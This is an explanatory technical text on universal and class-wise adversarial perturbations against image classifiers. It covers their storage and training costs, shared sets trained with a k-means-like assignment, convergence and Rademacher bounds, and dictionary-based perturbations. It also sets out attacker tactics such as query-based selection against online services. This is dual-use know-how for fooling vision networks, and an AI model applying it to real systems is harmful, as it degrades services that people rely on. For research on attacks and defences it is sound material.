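An ImageNet classifier needs a thousand class-wise perturbations. Storing them is only a minor obstacle to using the class-wise approach on large datasets. Computing time is a more serious one, and so is finding the right perturbation when the attacker doesn't know what a picture shows.

### Storage

Many ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a perturbation for such a network has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At 32 bits (four bytes) per value, it takes up 602,112 bytes, or about 0.60 MB. The sizes in the table are multiples of that figure and do not come from any paper. The row for 21,841 perturbations is for one per category in the full ImageNet collection. The last row is for one perturbation per pair of a true class and a different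 target class, which makes 1,000 × 999 perturbations.

| Number of perturbations | 32 bits per value | 8 bits per value | 1 bit per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 MB | 0.15 MB | 0.02 MB |
| 10 | 6.0 MB | 1.5 MB | 0.19 MB |
| 100 | 60 MB | 15 MB | 1.9 MB |
| 1,000 | 602 MB | 151 MB | 19 MB |
| 21,841 | 13.2 GB | 3.3 GB | 411 MB |
| 999,000 | 601.5 GB | 150.4 GB | 18.8 GB |

A thousand perturbations at full precision take up slightly more space than the weights of VGG-16 and six times as much as those of ResNet-50, two of the networks under attack. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, which take up 553 MB at 32 bits, and ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million, which take up 102 MB. A laptop or a server can easily store the perturbations. The ImageNet training images, which most attackers would need to optimise them, take up well over 100 GB.

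Storing each value in 8 bits instead of 32 often makes no difference, because an ordinary image file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, and saving the perturbed picture rounds off any fraction in the perturbation anyway. At a budget of 10, each rounded value is one of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10. That fits in five bits, so a thousand perturbations need 94 MB.

Gupta and colleagues' formula changes every value by either +ε or −ε, so one bit per value stores its perturbations exactly. An attacker who has the network's weights can recompute them instead of storing them. Optimised perturbations can also have values between −ε and +ε. Keeping only their signs would change every such value to +ε or −ε, so the attacker would have to measure the fooling rate again.

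Larger images need more space. Inception-V3 normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a thousand perturbations for it need 1.07 GB. A full HD video frame has 6.2 million values, so a thousand perturbations of that size need about 25 GB, which still fits on a cheap memory stick.

Storage matters when the attack has to run inside a small device. If an attacker can hide 8 MB of data in a camera's software, that is enough for 13 perturbations at 32 bits per value, 53 at 8 bits or 425 at one bit. A thousand would not fit even at one bit, so the attacker would have to use a smaller set or attack only some of the classes.

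Other settings limit the number of perturbations an attacker can use, regardless of memory. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) points out that adversarial perturbations can also work as objects placed in the physical world. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, would add the same pattern to every frame. The attacker could not swap it for each picture, so a set of a thousand would be useless.

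Research on class-wise perturbations and shared sets mostly focuses on concerns other than memory. Gupta and colleagues stress speed. Their formula was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier attack that also needs no training data, and they note that universal perturbations let an attacker alter a lot of data with little computation. Benz and colleagues object to class-wise attacks because the true class is unknown, and do not discuss storage. For shared sets, the abstract of *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* lists flexibility, interpretability and diversity as the advantages. In the published version, *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint*, Patracone, Viallard and colleagues (2024) promise more interpretable, diverse and transferable attacks. A small set also saves memory, but neither abstract gives this as a reason for using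 one.

### Training time and training images

The timings that Shafahi and colleagues published give a rough estimate of how long it would take to optimise a thousand perturbations. Their gradient method went through 5,000 images ten times, which took 482 seconds on Inception-V1 and 953 seconds on VGG-16. Repeating this for each of a thousand classes would take 5.6 days and 11 days on the same hardware. The 2016 algorithm, which they ran on the same number of images, would take 114 days and 70 days respectively.

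These estimates are probably too high for the gradient method. The 2012 version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, with at most 1,300 in each class. Ten passes over each class's own images would take about a quarter of the computation, or one and a half to three days. Newer graphics processors are also much faster than those of 2018, and several machines can share the work because each class is a separate job. Optimising a thousand perturbations therefore takes far more computation than optimising one, but a research group could easily do it.

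Computing power can still be a constraint for people with ordinary equipment. HKHLR, a centre for high-performance computing in the German state of Hesse, reports that researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt used the Lichtenberg computing cluster to compare two algorithms for universal perturbations in a 2025 project, mainly because the algorithms needed significantly more power than a typical home PC provides. A home PC could easily store a thousand perturbations, however.

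Training images could also run short, because a class-wise perturbation has only the images of its own class, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could train one universal perturbation on 10,000 images from all classes. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 images, which is probably enough, since the double-targeted attack worked well with 1,000 per class on a harder task.

The full ImageNet collection has fewer images per category. It has about 14 million images, or 650 per category on average, and many categories have far fewer. An attacker who wanted a perturbation for each of the 21,841 categories would need only 13.2 GB of disk space, but might not find enough images of the rarer categories. Images are also scarce in face recognition, where Zhong and Deng had at most ten photographs of each person. Recognition networks commonly take faces of 112 × 112 pixels, so a million masks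 at 32 bits per value would need about 151 GB, though each person only needs to store their own.

### Memory during training

Training a perturbation takes more memory than storing it. Adam, the optimiser Benz and colleagues use, keeps two running averages for every value it adjusts, one of the gradient and one of its square. With the perturbation and its current gradient, this makes four numbers per value, or 2.4 MB per perturbation. Rounding to 8 bits doesn't help during training, because the optimiser's small steps would often round to zero.

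An attacker who trains the perturbations one after another needs only the 2.4 MB for one perturbation at any time. Training them all together takes 2.4 GB for 1,000 classes and 53 GB for 21,841, which is more than many graphics processors can hold. This is necessary in Benz and colleagues' class-wise adversarial training, a defence that updates the network and the perturbations in the same step.

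Even 2.4 GB is modest next to the memory the network itself uses. The first layer of VGG-16 turns each picture into 64 maps of 224 × 224 values, which take up 12.8 MB. For a batch of 256 pictures, that comes to 3.3 GB, and training has to keep the outputs of many later layers too.

Joint training has another difficulty, which comes from how few classes appear in a random batch. If all $K$ classes are equally common, a batch of $B$ images contains on average

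$$K\left[1-\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{B}\right]$$

different classes. For $K=1{,}000$ and $B=256$ this is about 226. The other 774 perturbations receive no new information from the batch, and most of the 226 receive a gradient from a single picture. On CIFAR-10, a batch of the same size contains about 26 pictures of each class, so every perturbation gets an average over many pictures at every step.

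A gradient from one picture partly reflects that picture's details, which makes training noisier. Ordinary Adam also keeps moving the perturbations for the 774 absent classes along their old running averages unless the programmer prevents it. A simple remedy for both problems is to fill each batch with, say, 32 pictures from each of eight classes and update only those eight perturbations. Benz and colleagues tested their training method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet, so its performance with a thousand classes remains unmeasured.

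### Pairs and combinations of labels

Storage and computing time grow much faster when the attacker wants control over both the true class and the wrong label. One perturbation per ordered pair of ImageNet classes makes 999,000 perturbations, or 601.5 GB at 32 bits. They would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, but computing them at 482 to 953 seconds each would take between 15 and 30 years on the hardware that Shafahi and colleagues used.

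An attacker rarely needs the whole set. A targeted universal perturbation sends images of any class to its target, so a thousand of them, one for each ImageNet class, cover every possible wrong label. Perturbations for specific pairs of source and target classes are useful only when the attack should leave predictions for other classes unchanged. The double-targeted attack only partly achieved this on ImageNet.

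The number of label combinations grows faster still. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, study networks that list every kind of object in a picture, such as "road, person, vehicle". An attacker may want to change any subset of these labels and leave the rest as they are. With $|C|$ possible labels there are $2^{|C|}$ subsets, and Mahmood and Elhamifar say that making a separate perturbation for each takes exponential time and space. For 25 labels, that would be 33.6 million perturbations, or about 20 TB at the picture size used above.

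They learn one perturbation per label and add up those for the labels under attack, which reduces the number of perturbations from $2^{|C|}$ to $|C|$. For 25 labels, the perturbations take up 15 MB. They report that naively combining label-wise perturbations does not produce successful attacks, so they train each one with randomly weighted amounts of the others added to make it work when they are combined. They also require the perturbations to be orthogonal and add a penalty for changing labels outside the chosen subset. According to their abstract, the results are comparable to those of methods whose resource requirements grow exponentially.

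Their experiments suggest that computing time becomes a problem before storage does. For comparison, they also trained perturbations directly for particular subsets of labels, which took so much computing time that they used only 25 labels from one dataset, 40 from another and 100 from a third. Even 25 labels give 53,130 subsets of five, and they tested only some of them. Storing one perturbation for each of the 53,130 would take about 32 GB, which fits on a phone, but each one would have to be trained separately on the dataset.

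### Finding the right perturbation

Someone who knows a picture's true class can look up the perturbation for that class with no extra computing. Someone who doesn't know it could try all thousand perturbations on the picture and keep one that works. For the 50,000 validation images, this takes up to 50 million forward passes (runs of the network on one picture). At an assumed speed of 1,000 passes per second, that would take up to 14 hours, or one second per image.

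Fourteen hours is acceptable for an experiment, but an attacker who has a copy of the network has little reason to run the search. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which together require about as much computation as three forward passes. A thousand trials, at one forward pass each, therefore require as much as about 330 gradient steps on the picture itself. One such step fooled VGG-16 on about 96% of images in Gupta and colleagues' test, so computing a perturbation for the picture takes much less computation than searching a stored set.

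A stored set is easier to justify when the attacker can only submit pictures and read the labels that come back. Without gradients, fitting a perturbation to each picture takes many queries. The attacker can instead submit the clean picture, add the perturbation stored for the returned label, and submit the result to check it. This takes two queries per picture, or 100,000 for the whole validation set. The attack can succeed even when the first label is wrong, because the fooling rate counts any change in the predicted label.

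The attacker in this setting has to compute the perturbations on a different network, which makes them less reliable. In Gupta and colleagues' transfer tests, sets of perturbations computed on one network fooled the other networks on 16% to 49% of images. The researchers chose the perturbations by true class, so the rates could differ somewhat when the attacker chooses by the returned label.

If the first perturbation fails, the attacker can try others until one succeeds. The number of queries needed depends on how much overlap there is between the sets of images that the perturbations fool. If the perturbations mostly fail on the same images, the attacker will make nearly a thousand queries for each of those images and gain little. A service that charges for queries or blocks users who submit near-identical pictures would make this search impractical long before storage became a problem.

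An attack that stores few patterns can still need a lot of computation for each picture. In *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021) store eight patterns for a small CIFAR-10 network but mix them in different proportions for each picture, and finding the proportions took 1.5 seconds per attack on a laptop. Choosing one pattern from a small set is much simpler. Trying each of ten perturbations on all 50,000 validation images takes 500,000 forward passes, or about eight minutes at 1,000 pictures per second.

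## A small shared set from which each image takes one perturbation

A class-wise scheme needs one perturbation per class and requires the attacker to know each image's class. A shared set avoids both constraints. The attacker trains L perturbations, with L as small as desired, and gives each image the one that works best on it.

Patracone and colleagues posted this idea in March 2022 as *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They revised the paper in June 2023 and June 2024, and presented it at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in September 2024. The published title and abstract drop the word "semi-universal" and describe the method as an extension of universal attacks. The abstract also adds a theoretical result on transfer to other networks.

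### From one perturbation to one per image

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training images and $\ell(x+v)$ an attack loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the label it gave to the clean image $x$. The attacker looks for L perturbations that solve

$$\max_{\|v_1\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ \dots,\ \|v_L\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{1\le j\le L}\ \ell(x_i+v_j).$$

For each image, the inner maximum selects the perturbation in the set that works best. The outer maximum adjusts the perturbations to make the average of these best results as high as possible. A perturbation that has no effect on an image does not lower this average, because that image uses another one.

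When L = 1, the inner maximum has only one option, so the formula becomes the average loss under a single perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues maximised this average, with a cap on the loss. If the loss is 1 when an image's label changes and 0 otherwise, the average is the fooling rate that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to raise.

With L = n, there are as many perturbations as images, and the problem splits into n separate ones:

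$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le n}\ell(x_i+v_j)\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+v).$$

The left side cannot be larger, because the member each image takes is one of the perturbations within the budget. The two sides are equal when $v_i$ is the best perturbation for each image $x_i$, which is an image-specific attack.

The best achievable value never falls as L increases between these extremes, since an extra member could duplicate an existing one. A shared set of 1,000 can also do at least as well on the training images as 1,000 class-wise perturbations, because the attacker could start with the class-wise set and let each image switch to any member that works better. Both results apply to the best possible sets, which a training run may not find.

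The 2022 abstract of *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that experiments on benchmark datasets support this link between universal and image-specific attacks as the number of perturbations grows. The formula doesn't show how quickly the change happens, but an experiment by Park and colleagues gives a hint.

They asked whether sharing one perturbation between two images is like splitting the budget between them. On their ten-class version of ImageNet, they compared perturbations shared by random pairs of images, at a Euclidean budget of 6, to perturbations made for single images at a budget of 3. As in their other experiments, they trained new networks on the perturbed images and tested them on ordinary photographs. The networks trained with single-image perturbations were much more accurate.

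Splitting the budget therefore doesn't explain the loss when two images share a perturbation. The researchers conclude that perturbations computed on several images together are fundamentally different from those computed on one. A set with one perturbation for every two images may already behave quite differently from an image-specific attack. But the loss could be smaller than in their experiment, because they paired images at random, while a shared set groups images that respond to the same pattern.

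### Joint and separate training

An attacker could also make a shared set by running an ordinary universal attack L times from different starting points, but this can waste some members of the set, as a made-up example with six images shows. Suppose the budget allows patterns that fool the network on the images in the table, and no pattern fools it on more than four.

| Training | First perturbation fools | Second perturbation fools | Coverage |
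|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Joint | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 6 of 6 |

When the two perturbations are trained separately, each is optimized to fool as many images as possible, so both end up fooling images 1, 2 and 3, which are easy to fool. The second fools only one image that the first does not, image 5. Joint training counts each fooled image once, even if both perturbations fool it. Each jointly trained perturbation fools only three images, fewer than either separately trained one, but together they fool every image.

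Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different ordering of the images, and found them nearly orthogonal. Nearly orthogonal perturbations can still fool the network on the same images, so their angles are little evidence of how many images they cover together. An attacker who wants to know whether a second perturbation is useful has to count the images on which it fools the network and the first does not.

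A third option is to train the perturbations in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. In the table's example, this would work as well as joint training. The first perturbation would fool images 1 to 4, leaving images 5 and 6 to train the second, and the pattern for {4, 5, 6} fools both.

Sequential training can still miss the best pair, because it never revises the first choice. Suppose instead that the only available patterns fool images {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The first perturbation would fool the largest group, {1, 2, 4, 5}, leaving images 3 and 6. No pattern fools both, so the two perturbations together would fool only five images. The jointly optimal pair, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, fools all six.

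Choosing L groups to cover as many items as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. Always adding the group that covers the most new items achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. For perturbations, this bound assumes that the attacker finds the best one at every step, which no attack on a deep network can guarantee.

Real perturbations do appear to fool different sets of images. Li, Liao and colleagues train several perturbations together, a method they call boosting universal adversarial attack, and report that each one fools the network on a large but substantially different set. They describe these sets as often complementary, as in the bottom row of the table.

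When a flat boundary separates two classes, fooling the network on images of both takes two perturbations. A perturbation that pushes images from class A into class B also pushes images of class B further from the boundary, so it can fool the network only on images of class A. Adding the opposite perturbation makes it possible to fool the network on every image close enough to the boundary. The side an image starts on determines which of the two it needs.

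In the same way, a second member that favours a different label can change the pictures that already have the first one's dominant label.

### Assigning images and updating perturbations

The objective combines two decisions, which member each image takes and what the members look like. Each is much easier once the other is fixed, so a natural algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with L different perturbations, for example random ones within the budget.
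2. Add every perturbation to every training image, run the network on the results, and assign each image to the perturbation that gives it the highest attack loss.
3. For each perturbation, compute the gradient of the average loss over the images assigned to it, and take a small step that increases this loss.
4. Project each perturbation back to the budget, as in the universal attacks.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat until the assignments and the average loss stop changing much.

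Step 2 cannot lower the average, since each image keeps its current perturbation or moves to a better one. Step 3 and the projection cannot lower it either if the step size is small enough. The perturbations must start out different because identical ones would tie on every image. If the program always broke ties in favour of the first, it would assign every image to that one and the others would never change.

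The method resembles k-means clustering, which divides data points into k groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its points. Here the perturbations correspond to the centres, and the attack loss replaces distance. Images in the same group need not look alike, as long as they are vulnerable to the same perturbation. K-means can calculate its new centres exactly, while a perturbation for a deep network can only be improved step by step.

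*Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* assigns perturbations to images without supervision, according to its abstracts, and k-means also forms its groups this way. The 2022 version reports that the learned perturbations show strong patterns that indicate similarities between training images of different classes. A class-wise scheme would miss such similarities because it always separates images with different labels.

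Like k-means, the method also has the weakness that its result depends on the starting point. In the six-image example, if the method starts from the separately trained pair, neither perturbation fools the network on image 6, so that image is assigned to whichever perturbation comes closer to doing so.

Suppose the second comes closer, and that images 1, 2 and 3 respond more strongly to the first. The second perturbation is then updated only on images 5 and 6. Since it no longer has to fool the network on images 1, 2 and 3, its updates can lead it to the pattern that fools {4, 5, 6}, raising coverage to six.

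If the algorithm assigns image 6 to the first perturbation instead, the second has only image 5, which it already fools, so it changes little. The first perturbation has five images but can fool only four of them, so the algorithm may stop with five images covered. Running it from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces this risk. A programmer can also restart a perturbation that has few or no assigned images, using images that no perturbation in the set fools.

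### The extra work of assignment

Assigning each image its best perturbation adds computation that ordinary universal attacks don't need. With L shared perturbations, each image needs L forward passes to find the best one and one backward pass to compute its gradient. If a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to $L+2$ forward passes per image, compared with three for a single perturbation. Ten perturbations therefore take four times as much computation as one, and a hundred take 34 times as much.

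At the speed Shafahi and colleagues measured on Inception-V1, where one perturbation took 482 seconds, this comes to about 32 minutes for ten perturbations and four and a half hours for a hundred. Both estimates assume the same 5,000 images and ten passes. Each perturbation in a set of ten is trained on only about a tenth of the images, so it may need more images or more passes to become as strong as a single perturbation.

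Step 2 is slow on large datasets. With ten perturbations and all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, it takes 12.8 million forward passes, or about three and a half hours at 1,000 per second, before the algorithm updates any perturbation. The 2022 version of *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* therefore proposes two algorithms, one for small datasets and one for large ones.

The usual way to handle a large dataset is to work on random batches. The program draws, say, 256 images, assigns a perturbation to each, updates the perturbations and draws the next batch. The assignment then takes 2,560 forward passes per update, or less than three seconds at the same speed. The program doesn't need to store assignments, because it recomputes an image's assignment each time the image is drawn.

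If the groups are about equal in size, each of ten perturbations receives about 26 of the 256 images. A small shared set therefore avoids the noisy gradients of joint class-wise training, where each gradient comes from a single image.

### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2016 algorithm had no guarantee that its outer loop would converge. *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gives a convergence guarantee for shared sets "under Lipschitz continuity assumptions". A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed number C, moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most C times that distance.

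Convergence proofs for gradient methods usually apply this condition to the gradient. The gradient then changes little over short distances, so a step of at most 1/C times the gradient cannot increase the average loss. Without such a limit, the slope could reverse just beyond the current point, and even a tiny step might overshoot.

The inner maximum causes a difficulty here. When two members are equally good for an image, a slight change can switch the image from one to the other, and the gradient jumps. One can avoid this by treating the assignments as variables in their own right:

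$$\max_{v,\,a}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{L}a_{ij}\,\ell(x_i+v_j),\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{L}a_{ij}=1.$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of image i assigned to perturbation j. If the perturbations are fixed, the sum is largest when all of each image's weight is on its best perturbation, so this problem has the same best value as the original one. If the weights are fixed, the sum is as smooth as the attack loss. The weights only average losses, and each image still receives a single perturbation. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, instead use weights to add several perturbations together.

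Patracone and colleagues cite work by Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter on the convergence of several methods that alternate between groups of variables in this way, including ones that combine gradient steps with projection. Such results typically show that the iterations converge to a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order.

A stationary point can be far from the best set. The run that ended with five of six images would count as having converged. The guarantee also does not cover the attack's fooling rate, so an attacker still has to measure it.

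Common networks do not strictly meet the smoothness condition on the gradient either. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A smooth activation function would remove these jumps, but C could still be so large that the permitted steps are too small to be useful. In practice, attackers choose a step size by trial and check that the loss improves.

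### How coverage carries over to new images

A large shared set could do well on the training images by memorising them. In the extreme case of L = n, each image has its own perturbation, and full coverage of the training set is almost no evidence that the perturbations will work on other images. Patracone and colleagues therefore prove a bound on how well the perturbations fool the network on unseen examples. The bound has the classical form, but it measures the complexity of the set of allowed perturbations rather than of a set of models.

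For a shared set V, let $g_V(x)=1$ if no member fools the network on image $x$, and $g_V(x)=0$ if at least one does. Let $\hat R(V)$ be the average of $g_V$ over the n training images and $R(V)$ its average over the distribution they come from. Coverage of the training images is then $1-\hat R(V)$. Written for these quantities, the classical bound says that, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of training images, every set V within the budget satisfies

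$$R(V)\ \le\ \hat R(V)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term accounts for chance in which images are sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For a 95% guarantee, it is about four percentage points with 10,000 images.

The middle term contains the empirical Rademacher complexity. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the standard definition for a general class of functions. Applied to shared sets, it becomes

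$$\mathrm{Rad}_S=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g_V(x_i)\right],$$

where S is the training sample and each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The complexity measures how well the attacker can fit random coin tosses, one for each training image, by choosing a set of perturbations that fails on the images with heads and works on those with tails. The tosses are unrelated to the images, so a set that matches them has only memorised the sample. If the attacker can find a matching set for every possible series of tosses, the complexity is about 0.5, the middle term is about 1, and the bound is useless. If no set does much better than chance, the complexity is close to zero and results on the training images carry over to new ones.

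The complexity cannot fall when L increases, because a larger set can reproduce a smaller one by repeating members. It usually falls with more training images, because the same number of perturbations must match more coin tosses.

#### A rough calculation for ImageNet

A simpler argument, separate from Patracone and colleagues' bound, shows the effect of L and n in numbers. At a budget of 10 and with whole-number pixel changes, each of the 150,528 values in a perturbation has 21 options. L perturbations can therefore take at most $21^{150{,}528L}$ forms. A standard inequality limits the chance that any one of these sets looks much better on the sample than it really is. Adding up the chances for all the sets gives, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

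$$R(V)-\hat R(V)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{150{,}528\,L\,\ln 21+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The gap in this formula grows with the square root of L and shrinks with the square root of n. An attacker who doubles the number of perturbations must also double the number of images to keep nearly the same guarantee.

With all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the formula guarantees that a single perturbation's failure rate is at most 42 percentage points higher on new images than on the training images. The bound rises to 60 points for two perturbations and 95 for five, and for six or more the formula gives no guarantee. Guaranteeing a gap below ten points would take about 23 million images per perturbation, more than the full ImageNet collection contains.

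Actual universal perturbations generalize far better than this. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' main experiment, which used only 10,000 training images, the fooling rates on training and validation images differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The formula covers every possible pattern, including those that would fit a few images by accident, while the attacks mostly find patterns that affect a wide range of images.

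Rademacher complexity can give a better estimate because it takes account of the network and the images. A linear score $w^\top x$ is a simple example. Adding a perturbation $v$ changes the score by $w^\top v$ on every image, so the attacker cannot raise it on some images and lower it on others to match the coins. If the attack loss is the score itself and no pixel value may change by more than ε, the complexity is at most

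$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The number of pixels matters only through $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Extra members neither change the complexity nor bring any benefit in this example, because every image would choose the same member. In general, a larger set is useful because different images can take different members, and it can overfit only to the extent that they do.

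Researchers who study defenses also use Rademacher complexity to ask whether a robust model will stay robust on new images. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) vary the model and let the attacker respond. They find that for two-class linear classifiers, adversarial attacks never lower the complexity, and that it always depends on the number of input dimensions unless the weight vector's norm $\|w\|_1$ is bounded. Patracone and colleagues instead fix the model and vary only the perturbations.

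Patracone and colleagues also extend their bound to transfer, where an attacker trains the perturbations on one network and uses them on another. Any such bound has to account for the difference between the networks as well as the size of the training sample. More images give a more precise estimate of how the perturbations affect the first network, but a second network may respond differently to the same images.

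### Evidence from the experiments

According to the published abstract, the method can improve the performance of a state-of-the-art gradient-based universal perturbation, and its attacks are more interpretable, diverse and transferable. The abstracts give no fooling rates or values of L for these findings, so they support the general idea of a shared set but don't show how much a second or tenth perturbation adds.

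The published paper cites the sources of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each and images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. This suggests that at least some of the evidence comes from small datasets, and none of the abstracts mentions a result on ImageNet. With ten classes, a second perturbation can fool images that the first misses because they already have its dominant label, so adding a second may help more than it would on ImageNet.

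The comparison methods are another reason for caution. The released code includes two baselines, UAP and Fast-UAP. UAP is the usual abbreviation for the 2016 algorithm, and Fast-UAP is a 2021 method by Dai and Shu that speeds up the computation by using the orientations of perturbation vectors. Later single perturbations are much stronger than the 2016 ones on most of the networks in the earlier comparison, so a shared set that beats an early universal attack might not beat the best current one by much.

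A fair test would train a single perturbation and a shared set with the same loss, images and amount of computation, and report results for both. It should also include L separately trained perturbations, with a free choice among them for each image. Without that comparison, one cannot tell whether an improvement comes from joint training or from having several attempts at each image.

### Choosing a perturbation without the true label

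The attacker can choose from a shared set without knowing a picture's true class. They compare the network's label for the clean picture with its label for each perturbed version and keep a perturbation that changes the label. With ten perturbations, this takes at most eleven forward passes.

Some of these changes will correct a wrong label instead of causing an error, and an attacker without the true label cannot tell which. This matters little when the network is accurate on clean images.

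Choosing a perturbation for each image requires access to the network or a good substitute. As with a class-wise set, searching the shared set makes most sense when the attacker can see the network's labels but not its gradients. With gradients, the attacker could fit a perturbation to each image instead.

An attacker who sends images to an online service needs at most L + 1 queries per image, including one for the clean image. Trying the most successful perturbation first usually reduces the number of queries. In the example with six images, an attacker using the jointly trained pair needs two queries for each of images 1 to 3 and three for each of images 4 to 6, an average of 2.5.

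An attacker who cannot query the target at all has to use another network, a surrogate, both to train the perturbations and to choose one for each image. A perturbation chosen because it works on the surrogate may fail on the target, even when another in the set would have succeeded.

A suitable surrogate may also be hard to find. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) points out that most research on transferable attacks assumes a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target, and that real attackers can rarely meet this condition. Collecting surrogates for different tasks takes considerable time and resources.

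Li and colleagues choose the perturbation for each image with a separate neural network, which they train at the same time as the perturbations. Given a new image, the network selects the perturbation that it predicts will work best, so the attacker doesn't need the true label or trial runs on the target. The network requires some storage and computing time, and its mistakes lower the fooling rate.

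These mistakes matter more for jointly trained perturbations than for separately trained ones. In the six-image example, each separately trained perturbation fools the network on four images, so picking one at random gives an average fooling rate of 67%. Each jointly trained perturbation fools it on only three, so a random pick gives 50%.

The jointly trained pair reaches a 100% fooling rate only if every image gets the right perturbation. The two perturbations fool the network on different images, with no overlap, so the pair's fooling rate equals the share of images for which the selector chooses correctly. The selector must be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat a single perturbation that fools four of the six images.

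Coverage is thus the highest fooling rate a shared set can achieve, and an attacker reaches it by trying the set's perturbations on the target network. An experiment measures coverage if it picks the best perturbation for each test image after seeing the target's outputs. An attacker who relies on a surrogate or a selection network should expect a lower rate, and a paper on such an attack should report both rates.

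## Building perturbations from a few shared directions

A shared set gives each image one stored perturbation, unchanged. An attacker can get much more variety from the same storage by adding several stored patterns together, in proportions that suit the image. The perturbation for image $x_i$ is then

$$v_i = Dc_i = c_{i1}d_1+c_{i2}d_2+\dots+c_{iM}d_M .$$

The stored patterns $d_1,\dots,d_M$ are called atoms, and they form the columns of a matrix $D$ called a dictionary. All images use the same atoms, but each image $i$ has its own list of $M$ weights, $c_i$. A negative weight flips the atom's sign, and a weight of zero leaves the atom out. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 is the same as choosing one member of a shared set.

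With a single atom, only the strength and sign of the pattern can vary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a scheme like this when they retrained a network on perturbed pictures. They fixed the perturbation's direction and gave each picture the smallest multiple that fooled the network.

For images of 224 × 224 pixels, 100 atoms take up 60 MB at 32 bits per value, the same as a shared set of 100 perturbations. The weights add 400 bytes per image, or 20 MB for the whole ImageNet validation set. Storing a separate perturbation for each of those 50,000 images would take 30 GB.

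Finding the weights takes more computation than choosing a perturbation from a set. The attacker usually runs a gradient method, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute $g$, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient with respect to the weights is then $D^\top g$. With 100 atoms, the dictionary adds about 30 million multiplications per step, while one forward pass of VGG-16 takes about 15 billion. A step therefore takes about as long as in an ordinary image-specific attack, and an attacker with full access to the network saves little or no time by using a dictionary.

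The saving is much larger for an attacker who can see the network's scores but not its gradients. Estimating a gradient by changing one input value at a time takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. With 100 atoms, changing one weight at a time takes 101.

### Evidence that images share directions

A small dictionary can only work if different images are vulnerable in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by computing the smallest perturbation that takes each of many images to its decision boundary. They scaled these perturbations to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that best matches all the columns, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value σ that measures how well it matches. For $n$ columns, the first $M$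 directions together account for a share

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_M^2}{n}$$

of the columns' squared length, on average.

The singular values fell much faster than those of a matrix of random columns. The group then drew a random vector with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 directions and added it to images they had not used for the decomposition. This vector fooled the network on about 38% of them, compared with about 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

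This is good evidence that the directions overlap, but it doesn't show how well a dictionary of 100 atoms would work, because every image received the same random mixture. Weights fitted to each image should do better, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

An attacker can also use the best-matching direction as a universal perturbation. In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) run an existing image-specific attack on 64 images and take the top singular vector of the matrix whose columns are the resulting perturbations. They report fooling rates on VGG-16 and VGG-19 comparable to those of earlier universal attacks. The vector's sign is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ match the columns equally well. An attacker who adds the same vector to every image therefore has to try both signs and keep the better one,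 while a dictionary can use a different sign for each image.

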